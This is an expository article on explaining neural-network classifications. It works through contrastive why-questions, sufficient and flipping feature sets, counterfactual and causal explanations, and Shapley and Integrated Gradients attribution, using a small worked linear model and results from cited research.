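# What it means to explain why a trained neural network gave an input its label

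## What is being asked, and a small trained model to ask it of

In machine learning, to explain a prediction is to say why a trained model gave a particular input a particular label, such as why a network marked a scan as cancerous or why a bank's model classed an applicant as a bad risk. The field that tries to produce such explanations is called explainable AI. Some of the demand for it is legal. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the European AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people deploying them can interpret the output.

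Researchers do not agree on what would make such an answer correct. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, remark that the word "explanation" has no consistent definition in machine learning. Haufe and colleagues argue that many popular methods are algorithms with no stated problem to solve, so whatever the algorithm highlights counts as the explanation.

### The vocabulary of supervised learning

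Supervised learning means finding a function from examples. A dataset is a list of examples, each with some measured features and the recorded value of a target, which is the thing to predict. In a model for patients in critical care, the features would include age and pre-existing conditions, and the target would be whether the patient died or survived. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A neural network passes the features through many layers of simple arithmetic units and may have billions of parameters, but two are enough to show the principle. For any input, the formula gives a number called the score, and a fixed rule turns the score into a class, called the label. A common rule for two classes is to use the sign of the score. Networks with many classes compute one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score.

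Training sets the parameters. A loss measures how far the scores lie from the recorded targets, and an optimiser changes the parameters so as to bring the loss down. The usual optimiser is some form of gradient descent: work out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter, take a small step in the direction that lowers it fastest, and repeat. Chance usually comes in too, for instance through the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Dataset, loss, optimiser and random choices together make up the training procedure. It leaves behind a trained model with fixed parameters, which can then take inputs that were in no dataset. (People also call the recorded targets "labels", hence "labelled dataset". Where the two could come apart, "label" below means what the model gives and "target" what is the case.)

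### What the question leaves open

The question "Why did this input get this label?" can mean several things, depending on which alternative the asker has in mind, how much about the model is taken as given, and what sort of thing an answer may mention.

Philosophers have worked longest on the alternative. When a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied that that was where the money was. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, traces the philosophical use of the story to Garfinkel, who observed that Sutton had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. The journalist wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone, so Sutton's reply, though true, answered a different question.

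Van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, built this into a definition. He argued that to explain something is to answer a question that begins with "why", so anyone who wants a theory of explanation has to work out what such questions ask. In Miller's summary, such a question has a topic P and a contrast class X of alternatives, and its full form is "why P, in contrast to the other members of X?" The asker presupposes that P is true and the other members are false. An answer must be true and must be relevant by the question's own standard of relevance.

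The alternative, here called the contrast, affects how a classifier's label should be explained. Miller gives the example of a program that correctly labels a picture of a crow. It might highlight the beak, feathers, wings and feet when asked why it chose that label. But magpies have these features too, so if the question is why it chose crow rather than magpie, it should point to the magpie's white colouring instead. Miller takes the principle from Lipton, who held that to explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Such an explanation is also shorter, because it can leave out everything the two cases share.

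Temple's *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (2022 in its online edition) argues that the contrastive apparatus is unnecessary because the contrastive and plain readings, properly understood, are equivalent: to ask "why P rather than Q?" is to ask why "P and not Q" holds. Lipton's reply, as Miller reports it, was that an answer to that would have to explain both P and not-Q in full, which is more than the asker wants. The crow example seems to favour Lipton. For a program that gives each picture exactly one label, "crow and not magpie" and "crow and not emu" are both true exactly when "crow" is, yet a good answer to "why crow rather than magpie?" may be a poor answer to "why crow rather than emu?"

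Whether every why-question has a contrast is less clear. According to Miller's earlier survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), most authors think so, but Van Bouwel and Weber also allow plain-fact questions. People ask these out of curiosity about how something fits into the world, and the answer requires an unbroken causal chain. A developer who wants to know everything that went into a prediction may be asking a plain-fact question, but someone surprised by the prediction usually isn't.

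People also seldom state the contrast, so an explanation method that doesn't take it as input in effect relies on a guess. In an example from the same survey, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since heat is a reason for both. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how listeners infer the missing contrast. They gave about 200 people fifteen short stories about everyday actions. One group chose from three options the contrast that a questioner had in mind. Other groups judged, for the matching events, what could happen next, what was closest to what had happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead correlated best with the choice of contrast, at 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for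 prior expectation. Four language models did the same task, and their most common choice agreed with people's on between 5 and 12 of the fifteen stories. The stories were simple and the options were supplied, so real questions about a classifier may well be harder to interpret.

The question also depends on what the asker holds fixed. One may take the trained model as given and ask what about the input led to this label, or ask how the model came to give this label. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), a review, allows for both questions by defining a model as a fixed function with fixed parameters and including the procedure that fixed them in its specification. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) allows for only the first, because it defines a classifier as a function from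 inputs to classes, which one could in principle write out as a table with a row for every possible input. On this view, two models with the same table get the same explanations, even if they were produced in different ways.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the procedure vary. It defines the influence of a training example as the expected difference in some behaviour between the actual model and the model that would have resulted if that example had been treated differently. The difference is an expected one because retraining may involve chance. To complete the definition, one must specify the behaviour, the change to the example (removing it, or giving it more weight) and the way of retraining. Li and colleagues stress that different choices amount to different questions.

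*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of things an answer may mention: features of the input, examples in the training data, and internal components of the model, such as single units or whole layers. A separate research community grew up around each, but Zhang and colleagues argue that their methods are closely related, since each community perturbs something, takes gradients or fits a linear approximation, and then assigns scores. Even so, one kind of answer can't replace another. "Because of the patient's age" and "because of 40 similar patients in the training data" could both be right about the same prediction.

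### The model's label and the fact of the matter

"Why did the model give x the label y?" is easy to confuse with "why is x a y?", which is a question about the world. Hase and Bansal use "explanation" for what people say when asked the second question. One of their examples is the travel time by car from Addis Ababa to Dessie. The towns are 400 km apart by road and a car might average 50 km an hour, so the trip takes about 8 hours. This explains why the answer is correct, but not how a particular model arrived at it. The model may have done the division or memorised the number.

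The two questions can also have conflicting answers. Haufe and colleagues discuss models that predict whether a borrower will repay. An explanation may correctly identify a feature whose change would turn the model's output from refusal to approval without changing the borrower's actual chance of repaying. *A Formal Approach to Explainability* (Wolf, Galanti and Hazan, 2019), an early attempt at a general definition, uses separate notation for the learned function and the unknown target function, which ordinary phrases like "the reason for the diagnosis" don't distinguish.

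### The four-example model

A very small model makes it possible to put these questions to one prediction and compare the answers. Its dataset has four examples, each with two features, x₁ and x₂, and a target of +1 or −1:

| Example | x₁ | x₂ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| C | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the weights w₁ and w₂ are the only parameters, and the label is the sign of the score. The loss is half the average squared difference between score and target (the half merely tidies the derivative). Averaging over the four examples, its gradient works out as

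- for w₁: 2w₁ − w₂ − 1
- for w₂: w₂ − w₁

Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and, at each step, subtracts half the gradient from the weights. At the start every score is 0 and the gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step raises w₁ to 0.5. It leaves w₂ at 0 because, in the table, x₂ is 1 once and −1 once among the positive examples, and the same among the negative ones, so x₂ on its own does not help predict the target.

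After that first step B and C have exactly the right scores, while A and D, whose x₁ is zero, still score 0. The remaining error can shrink only if w₂ grows, and the second step raises w₂ to 0.25. This makes the scores for B and C slightly wrong, so w₁ then increases.

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Score of A | Score of B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 |
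| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.102 |
| limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The scores of D and C are always the negatives of the scores of A and B. The weights approach (1, 1), where the score is x₁ + x₂ and all four examples fit exactly. No other weights fit them exactly, because A alone requires w₂ = 1 and, given that, B requires w₁ = 1.

We want to explain the prediction for a new input, (0, 1). Its score is 0 + 1 = 1, so its label is +1. The input has the same features as A, which will matter when we turn to training examples. All of the score comes from x₂, which by itself gives no information about the target. x₂ has a nonzero weight because x₁ equals the target minus x₂ in every example, so adding x₂ to x₁ recovers the target. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

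The following sections give several different answers to why (0, 1) got the label +1. Two of them come from changing only the input it is compared with, while the model and the prediction stay the same. Miller separates "why P rather than Q?" from "why P here but Q there?", and the second form compares two cases that both occurred. If we ask why (0, 1) got +1 when D got −1, the answer has to be x₂, because the two inputs differ only in x₂. If we ask why it got +1 when C got −1, the answer has to be x₁, because these inputs differ only in x₁, even though x₁ is zero in (0, 1) and adds nothing to its score.

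The four examples and their arithmetic are not taken from a published study, but they follow a pattern that Haufe and colleagues use. A linear model is also a limited stand-in for a deep network. It has hardly any internal parts, and its training reaches the same end point whatever the random choices, which is generally not true of deep networks. Some points still carry over to deep networks. The main one is that if two definitions disagree about a sum of two terms, the network's size or opacity cannot be the cause.

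### Who holds what

Ignatiev and colleagues keep the trained function fixed and look for logical guarantees. They seek either a smallest set of feature values that determines the label whatever the other features are, or a smallest set of features whose values could be changed to change the label. Feature attribution methods, a far larger family, score each feature's importance to one output. Zhang and colleagues list Lundberg and Lee's SHAP and Sundararajan and colleagues' Integrated Gradients among the prominent ones. Haufe and colleagues think both kinds of explanation are misleading when they don't account for where the data came from. They argue that, for the purposes people usually have in mind, a method should call a feature important only if that feature is statistically associated with the target.

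Li and colleagues look for answers in terms of training examples, an approach that in modern machine learning goes back to Koh and Liang's 2017 work on influence functions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to know which internal parts of the network carried out the computation, and how. Van Fraassen holds that there is no correct answer until someone has asked a definite question in a definite context. Haufe and colleagues take a similar view, although they insist on formal definitions. They write that a regulator checking for the influence of sex or race, a physician worried about features with no biological relevance, and a developer who wants to prune unused inputs need different things, and that no single explanation can serve all three.

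## Explanation as the features that guarantee or change the label

If a bank's model approves an applicant "because she has a job and a good loan history" but refuses another applicant who has both, that explanation is incomplete. The logical view of explanation rules out such cases by requiring the reasons for a label to entail the label. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives the example of an applicant aged 30 with an income of 5,000, a job and a good loan history. Her job and loan history correctly explain her approval only if the network approves everyone with those two values, whatever their income and age.

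This requirement lets people who agree on the model and the possible inputs settle whether an explanation is correct, because a single counterexample refutes it and a proof that there are none establishes it. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that popular methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input, give no guarantee that an explanation is free of counterexamples. The requirement also resembles an older view in philosophy, Carl Hempel's, that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts. Here the trained model corresponds to the laws and the feature values to the facts.

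### Sufficient and flipping feature sets

Suppose a trained model gives an input v the label c, and the domain is the collection of inputs under consideration. A set of features S *guarantees* the label if every input in the domain that agrees with v on S has label c. A set T *can flip* the label if some input in the domain that agrees with v everywhere outside T has a different label. The set of all features always guarantees the label, so the interesting sets are the minimal ones. A sufficient feature set, called an abductive explanation in the literature, guarantees the label but would stop doing so if any feature were removed. A flipping feature set, called a contrastive explanation, can flip the label, but no smaller part of it can.

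A sufficient set is "smallest" here if no feature can be dropped without making it insufficient, even if another sufficient set has fewer features. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with three features in which the first alone is a sufficient set, and so are the second and third together. One prediction can therefore have several correct explanations of different sizes.

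The two kinds of set determine each other. A set "hits" a collection of sets if it shares at least one feature with each of them. The sufficient sets turn out to be the minimal hitting sets of the flipping sets, and the other way round. Ignatiev and colleagues cite this as a known result, and the proof is short:

1. S fails to guarantee the label exactly when some input agrees with v on S and has another label. That is the same as saying that the features outside S can flip it.
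2. Suppose S guarantees the label and T can flip it. If they had no feature in common, T would lie wholly outside S, so the features outside S could flip the label, which contradicts step 1. So S hits every set that can flip the label.
3. Now suppose S hits every set that can flip the label. S does not hit the set of features outside S, so that set can't flip the label, and by step 1 S guarantees it.

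A set of features therefore guarantees the label exactly when it shares at least one feature with every set that can flip the label. The minimal sets that guarantee the label are thus the minimal hitting sets of the sets that can flip it. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that the minimal sets that can flip the label are the minimal hitting sets of those that guarantee it.

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier on three features that are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1, and otherwise 0. The input (1, 0, 0) gets 0. Changing either x₂ or x₃ to 1 flips the output, so the flipping sets are {x₂} and {x₃}. A set that shares a feature with each of these must contain both x₂ and x₃, and fixing both at 0 does guarantee the output 0. x₁ is in neither the flipping sets nor the guaranteeing set.

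A classifier that outputs 1 if either of two features is 1 has the opposite pattern. At the input (1, 1), each feature is a sufficient set by itself, while the only flipping set contains both. Someone who looks for single features that change the label will find none and may wrongly conclude that neither matters.

In the four-example model, let x₁ take the values −2, 0 and 2 and let x₂ take −1 and 1. The trained model then gives these labels:

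| | x₂ = −1 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = −2 | −1 | −1 |
| x₁ = 0 | −1 | +1 |
| x₁ = 2 | +1 | +1 |

For our input (0, 1), fixing x₁ at 0 doesn't guarantee the label, since (0, −1) gets −1, and neither does fixing x₂ at 1, since (−2, 1) gets −1. So the only sufficient set is both features, and each feature alone is a flipping set. x₁ belongs in the explanation even though it adds nothing to the score, because at −2 it would have changed the label. For example B, the input (2, −1), x₁ = 2 guarantees the label by itself, so x₂ drops out even though it lowers the score by 1. On this view, a feature matters if its value could make a difference to the label, whereas Shapley values and other feature attributions try to measure how much it adds to the score.

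### Finding a sufficient set in a neural network

No one can write out the table for a real network, but a simple procedure needs only a verifier, a program that either finds an input with a different label or proves that none exists:

1. Start with every feature fixed at its value in v.
2. Take the features one at a time. Release the next feature, along with any released so far, and ask the verifier whether the label can now change.
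3. If it can't, leave the feature free. If it can, fix it again for good.

The features still fixed at the end guarantee the label. None of them can be freed without losing that guarantee, because a counterexample that made the procedure keep a feature fixed remains valid after more features are freed. The procedure calls the verifier once per feature. Testing the features in a different order may produce a different sufficient set.

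The computing time goes mainly to the verifier calls. The networks studied mostly use rectified linear units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The verifier uses a yes-or-no variable for whether each unit is on, and everything else is linear, so a standard solver for mixed integer linear programs can do the search. But a network with k units has up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) note in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* that such problems are generally NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

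Much recent work is aimed at avoiding the solver. Gomes and colleagues first push intervals through the network. Their example has two inputs, the first between 0 and 0.7 and the second between 0.2 and 0.5. At (0.7, 0.2), the two classes score 1.4 and 0.4. If the second input varies freely, interval arithmetic puts the first class between 1.1 and 1.7 and the other between 0.4 and 1.0. The first class wins even in the worst case, so the second input is unnecessary and the solver doesn't have to run. Overlapping intervals are inconclusive because they are wider than the true ranges, but they still simplify the solver's problem. Queiroz and colleagues instead cut the domain into slices and use a simpler form of the network on each. They report savings of up to 40% on deeper networks, though the overhead often outweighed the gain on small ones.

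Boumazouza and colleagues free many pixels at once. Testing each pixel separately isn't enough, because pixels that can be freed individually can't always be freed together. In the either-or classifier above, for example, either feature can be freed at (1, 1), but not both. Their method computes a linear upper bound on how far each other class's score could exceed the predicted class's, adds up the worst-case contributions of a batch of pixels, and frees the batch only if every other class would still score lower. Because the bounds are conservative, the method may keep pixels that an exact solver would have freed.

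| Source | Network | Inputs | Range of the free features | Average size of the set | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues | two hidden layers, 16 and 8 units | 7–60 | whole range | 20 features | 0.24 seconds |
| Gomes and colleagues | six layers of 8 units, digits | 784 | whole range | not given | 126 seconds |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | small convolutional network, digits | 784 | within 0.05 of the original | 114 pixels | 34 seconds |
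| Boumazouza and colleagues | small residual network, colour photographs | 1,024 | within 2/255 of the original | 548 or 783 pixels | about 32 minutes |

The new method took 126 seconds on a network where the original 2019 method took 459, but it was slower than the original on a smaller digit network. The last row has two sizes because Boumazouza and colleagues report different averages for two stages of their method. At either size, the explanation keeps more than half the image, and exact solvers ran out of time or memory on this network. Boumazouza and colleagues claim to produce consistently smaller explanations than the earlier tool VERIX+, but in their own results for a traffic-sign network, their sets averaged 333 features against 313 for VERIX+.

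The networks in the first row have at most 1,121 parameters. Exact guarantees over the whole domain are therefore practical for a model that might score loan applications from a few dozen columns, but far from feasible for a large language model.

### Counterfactual explanations

Someone refused a loan may care less about what guaranteed the refusal than about what would have prevented it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell popularised this kind of answer in a 2017 article on automated decisions and European data protection law. Their counterfactual explanation is an input close to the original that gets the label the person wanted. An applicant might be told, "With an income of 45,000 you would have been approved." Their method searches for an input that is close to the original and has a score close to the desired one. The method needs no access to the training data, and the applicant learns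 nothing from the explanation about the rest of the model.

The explanation depends heavily on how we measure distance. For the input (0, 1) in the four-example model, the nearest inputs with label −1 are (−2, 1) and (0, −1). Each changes one feature by 2, so they are equally close. Suppose we rescale the features so that each runs from 0 to 1, as is common before such a search. The change in x₁ then covers half its range, while the change in x₂ covers all of its range. This makes (−2, 1) closer, so the explanation is now the change in x₁, even though the model is the same.

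According to the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if P had been true, Q would have been true" holds if Q is true in all the closest possible worlds where P is true. In 2023, Liu and Lorini applied this account to classifiers by treating inputs as worlds and measuring distance by the number of features that differ. In the Boolean example, the closest inputs to (1, 0, 0) with label 1 are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so the full counterfactual is "if x₂ or x₃ had been 1, the label would have been 1." This is true even though (0, 1, 0) has x₂ = 1 and still gets 0, because that input is further from (1, 0, 0).

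A closest-world explanation has to list every closest input, and there can be many. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list them for models built from decision trees, and the search hit its five-minute limit in 428 of 3,755 cases. Among the rest, the median number of closest inputs was 19, but one case had 17,697. For networks with continuous inputs, the list may be infinite.

They therefore propose a compromise, the conjunctive counterfactual. It states which features to change, what their new values are, and which features to keep the same so that the new label holds whatever values the remaining features take. The Boolean example has two: "change x₂ to 1 and keep x₁ at 1, and the label becomes 1 whatever x₃ is", and "change x₃ to 1, and the label becomes 1 whatever the others are."

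The construction uses both earlier notions. It first finds a flipping set T and an input y that shows the flip, then finds a sufficient set for y's label. The sufficient set must contain all of T. If it didn't, an input that matched y on the sufficient set and the original input everywhere else would have y's label but differ from the original on only part of T. This is impossible because no smaller part of T can flip the label. The features to keep are those in the sufficient set but outside T.

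For the input (0, 1) in the four-example model, this distinguishes two features that the flipping sets do not. Setting x₁ to −2 makes the label −1 whatever x₂ is, but setting x₂ to −1 does so only if x₁ stays at 0 or falls, since (2, −1) gets +1. An applicant choosing which feature to change would want to know this, and a single counterfactual point wouldn't show it.

On small neural networks, Ignatiev and colleagues' conjunctive counterfactuals changed 2 features on average, and finding one took about 0.3 seconds. An implementation of Wachter's method changed about 20 features and found a valid answer in 89% of cases, but the comparison is a little unfair because it minimised total distance rather than the number of changes. The guarantee is also narrow. On average only 17% of the features were free to vary, and in 22% of cases none were, so the guarantee covered a single point. Choosing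 the new values more carefully raised the average to 22% and reduced the share of cases with no free features to 12%.

### Causes, and explanations relative to what might have been

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl based their account of explanation on the theory of causation. Their causal models consist of variables and equations describing how each variable depends on others. A context gives the values of the variables determined outside the model. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its own equation, and the remaining equations then determine the effects.

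In Halpern's later version of the definition, the values of a set of variables are an actual cause of an outcome if they meet three conditions. First, the variables had those values and the outcome occurred. Second, giving the variables some other values would have prevented the outcome, possibly with certain other variables held at their actual values. Third, no smaller set of those variables meets the first two conditions. Holding other variables fixed handles cases like that of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have broken it. Her throw still counts as a cause because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, the bottle would not have broken without her throw.

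When a classifier is seen from outside, no variables lie between the features and the label, and changing one feature doesn't change the others. The clause therefore has no effect, and an actual cause of the label is a set of features whose values can be changed to flip the label.

In this theory, an *explanation* is relative to the contexts the asker regards as possible. Roughly, some feature values explain the label if setting them would produce that label in every one of these contexts, and no smaller selection would do. If the contexts include every input in the domain, the explanations are again the sufficient feature sets. With fewer contexts, the explanation can be shorter. For (0, 1) in the four-example model, someone who thinks the input could only have been A or D gets the answer x₂, and someone who thinks it could only have been A or C gets x₁. The earlier contrasts with D and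 with C called for the same answers. The definition thus accommodates van Fraassen's contrast class and still gives each version of the question a definite answer.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) builds on Chockler and Halpern's adaptation of this definition to images. Each pixel has a variable that determines whether the original pixel is shown or replaced with a predefined masking value, and one output variable records whether the classification stays the same. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that preserves the label when the rest are masked. The paper's tool, ReX, approximates this. The pixels it returns are sufficient to preserve the label, but may include a few that aren't needed. On several sets of photographs, its explanations averaged 3–5% of the image, and one for a ladybug took up less than 1%.

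These explanations are far smaller than the pixel sets in the table, even though the pictures are much larger, mainly because they guarantee less. The label only has to stay the same under one kind of masking, whereas a solver has to show that no combination of values for the free pixels would change it. A patch covering 3% of the picture that keeps the label "ladybug" on a masked background might lose it on a background of leaves.

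The model with switches assumes that pixels are independent, yet neighbouring pixels in a photograph are correlated. Chockler and colleagues reply that this correlation is not causal, because covering part of a picture, or standing in front of the subject, doesn't change the pixels that remain visible. That seems right for pixels, but they concede that the assumption may fail for models that claim to learn causes, such as concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-named concepts and base the label on those. The assumption also looks less safe for a loan application, where a change of job usually changes the income.

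### Inputs that could never occur

The main objection to the logical view is that it requires an explanation to guarantee the label on every input that shares its features, including inputs that never occur. Most combinations of pixel values are noise that no camera would produce, and many combinations in a table of patients or borrowers are impossible. An explanation that must cover all of these will include some features only to exclude absurd cases. In the Boolean example, suppose that x₃ is never 1 unless x₂ is 1 too. Then x₂ = 0 ensures that x₃ = 0, so {x₂} alone explains the label of (1, 0, 0).

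How much this matters varies from case to case. In the four-example model, the inputs (2, 1) and (−2, −1) never occur, given how x₁ and x₂ relate to the target. Removing them changes nothing for (0, 1), because C and D rule out the one-feature explanations, and both are in the training data. But someone worried about attackers, who can submit any input, would not want a definition that ignores unnatural ones.

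The most common reply is to consider only inputs near the original, as Boumazouza and colleagues do. The hitting-set proof still works, because it doesn't require the domain to contain every combination of values, but the explanation now depends heavily on the radius. Suppose both features in the four-example model can vary continuously, each by at most ε from (0, 1). The score starts at 1, and each free feature can lower it by at most ε. If ε is below 0.5, the label can't change and the explanation is empty. Between 0.5 and 1, fixing either feature is enough. Above 1, both must be fixed. The model gives no basis for choosing among these radii. The empty case matters in practice, since Boumazouza and colleagues exclude images whose label can't change within the radius from their averages. This version explains why the label is stable near the input by identifying features that keep it stable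 when fixed, so it offers no explanation when the label is stable without fixing any.

A second reply keeps the whole domain but adds constraints that rule out impossible combinations, like the rule about x₂ and x₃ above. Ignatiev and colleagues cite several formal treatments, including one by Yu and co-workers that extracts the constraints from data. This answers the objection if the constraints are true. One can write down many such constraints for a table with columns such as age and years employed, but no one knows how to write down a constraint that specifies which images are possible photographs.

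A third reply uses prototypes instead of pixels. Soria and colleagues work with prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with stored parts of training images, called prototypes, and compute the scores from the similarities. The built-in explanation is the few prototypes that matched best. In a made-up example, a picture matches a royal penguin's beak with a similarity of 8 and four other prototypes with 1, 3, 1 and 2. Royal penguin scores 115 and emperor penguin 47, and the network's explanation is the beak. But that match doesn't guarantee the label. If another picture matches the royal penguin's beak equally well but also matches the emperor's beak at 6 and its yellow neck patch at 7, emperor penguin wins by 137 to 115.

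To repair this, Soria and colleagues add prototypes to the explanation until the similarities it includes, together with the bounds these imply for the remaining similarities, rule out every other class. Their method needs no external solver. The explanations needed about 9 prototypes on average for handwritten digits and 239 for a dataset of 200 bird species. Misclassified birds needed more prototypes than correctly classified ones (352 against 217). Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original short explanations were misleading on the networks they studied, but concede that their own are arguably too long for people to use. The original objection also applies in a new form, because the proof covers every set of similarities within the bounds, and some of those sets may not correspond to any image.

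None of the replies removes the need to choose a domain. This is a smaller problem than it may seem, because "whatever the other features are" means "whatever they might be", and the person asking usually has some idea of what they might be. But calling a set of features sufficient isn't a definite claim until the domain is stated.

### Where the training data come in

These definitions take the trained function as given, so the training data can affect an explanation only indirectly. The data often determine the domain. For example, the six inputs used above for the four-example model are all the combinations that can be formed from the values in its training table. The data may also supply the constraints, the values used for masking, or the prototypes. But the definitions never use the relationship between the features and the target, so x₂ still counts as a flipping set even though it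 is a suppressor. One can apply the same logic to training examples by asking which of them would flip the label if removed, but that question is about a different function, which maps datasets to labels.

The data matter much more when an explainer can't query the model and has only a sample of inputs with their labels. It may then report that a set of features guarantees a label only because the sample contains no counterexample. Suppose the sample contains only B, which is (2, −1) with label +1, and C, which is (−2, 1) with label −1. "x₂ = −1 guarantees +1" fits this sample, and so does "x₁ = −2 guarantees −1". But the input (−2, −1) meets both conditions and can't have both labels. Adding D to the sample refutes the first claim. Leila Amgoud and co-authors have studied such sample-based explainers axiomatically and found that some desirable properties are incompatible. An explainer can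 always avoid contradicting itself by citing every feature of the input, but such an explanation only restates the input.

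## Explanation as each feature's share of the output

The logical view puts a feature either inside or outside an explanation. When the score matters as a number, people often want to know how much each feature contributed to it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, mention a model that estimates insurance premiums from people's credit features. A customer whose premium is 300 above the usual one may want to know how much of that 300 comes from each feature. Explaining an output in this way means dividing the difference between its score and that of a reference case among the features.

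If the score is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, the division seems obvious. But if the score is x₁ × x₂ and both features are 1, the formula doesn't determine how to divide the result. Sundararajan and colleagues found no test for comparing rules that could distinguish a bad rule from a misbehaving model. A common test alters the pixels with the largest shares and checks that the score drops, but the score might drop only because the altered images look like nothing in the training data. Another test checks whether the shares fall on the object in the picture, which penalises a correct rule if the network relies on the background, such as the leaf under a butterfly. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore listed properties that any acceptable division should have, called axioms, and looked for a rule that satisfies them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting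 Model Predictions*, argued in the same way for a different rule, the Shapley value.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of cooperating players earns. It needs a value function v, which says what each subset of the players would earn without the others. For a classifier, the players are the features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. Let the features join one at a time in random order, and record how much v rises when feature i joins. The Shapley value of i is the average rise over all orders:

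φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and n is the number of features. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are only two orders, so

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

For the product x₁ × x₂, with an absent feature set to 0, each feature raises the score by 1 if it is added second and by 0 if it is added first. Averaged over the two orders, each gets ½. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice software estimates the average. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP is a family of such estimates.

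### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues started from practitioners' habit of multiplying each weight in a linear model by the feature's value. For a network, the obvious substitute for the weight is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with the feature. But this method can be badly misleading when the score levels off. In their one-feature example, the score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature would get no credit, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the score.

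Their remedy was to average the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the features being absent, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the full rise of 1. For images, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests a black picture as the baseline. The method needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations, whereas computing Shapley values for a 100 × 100 image takes 10,000 evaluations for each ordering of the pixels.

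### Which axioms, and what they settle

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare Integrated Gradients with the Shapley value that uses the same kind of baseline. The two methods share most of their axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement | Baseline Shapley | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The shares add up to the score minus the baseline's score | yes | yes |
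| Dummy | A feature that never affects the score gets 0 | yes | yes |
| Linearity | The shares for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their shares | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines get equal shares | yes | yes |
| Scale invariance | Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes nothing | yes | yes |
| Demand monotonicity | If the score never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature never lowers its share | yes | no |
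| Proportionality | If the score depends only on the features' sum and the baseline is zero, shares are proportional to the features' values | no | yes |

Each method is the only one that satisfies a suitable selection from this list, so the choice between them depends on the last two rows. When the output is the cube of x₁ + x₂, at (5, 1) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. When the output is the smaller of two features, at (1, 3) with the same baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that a preference between these answers seems "somewhat subjective".

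Both methods also satisfy implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same shares. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* treats this requirement as fundamental, which aligns the view with those who take the trained function as given. Some faster approximations violate it, including Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP, which works through a network layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi compare this to computing x₁x₂x₃ in two stages, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of zero. Multiplying x₁ and x₂ first gives shares of ¼, ¼ and ½, while multiplying x₂ and x₃ first gives ½, ¼ and ¼. Applied to the whole function, the Shapley value gives each feature ⅓.

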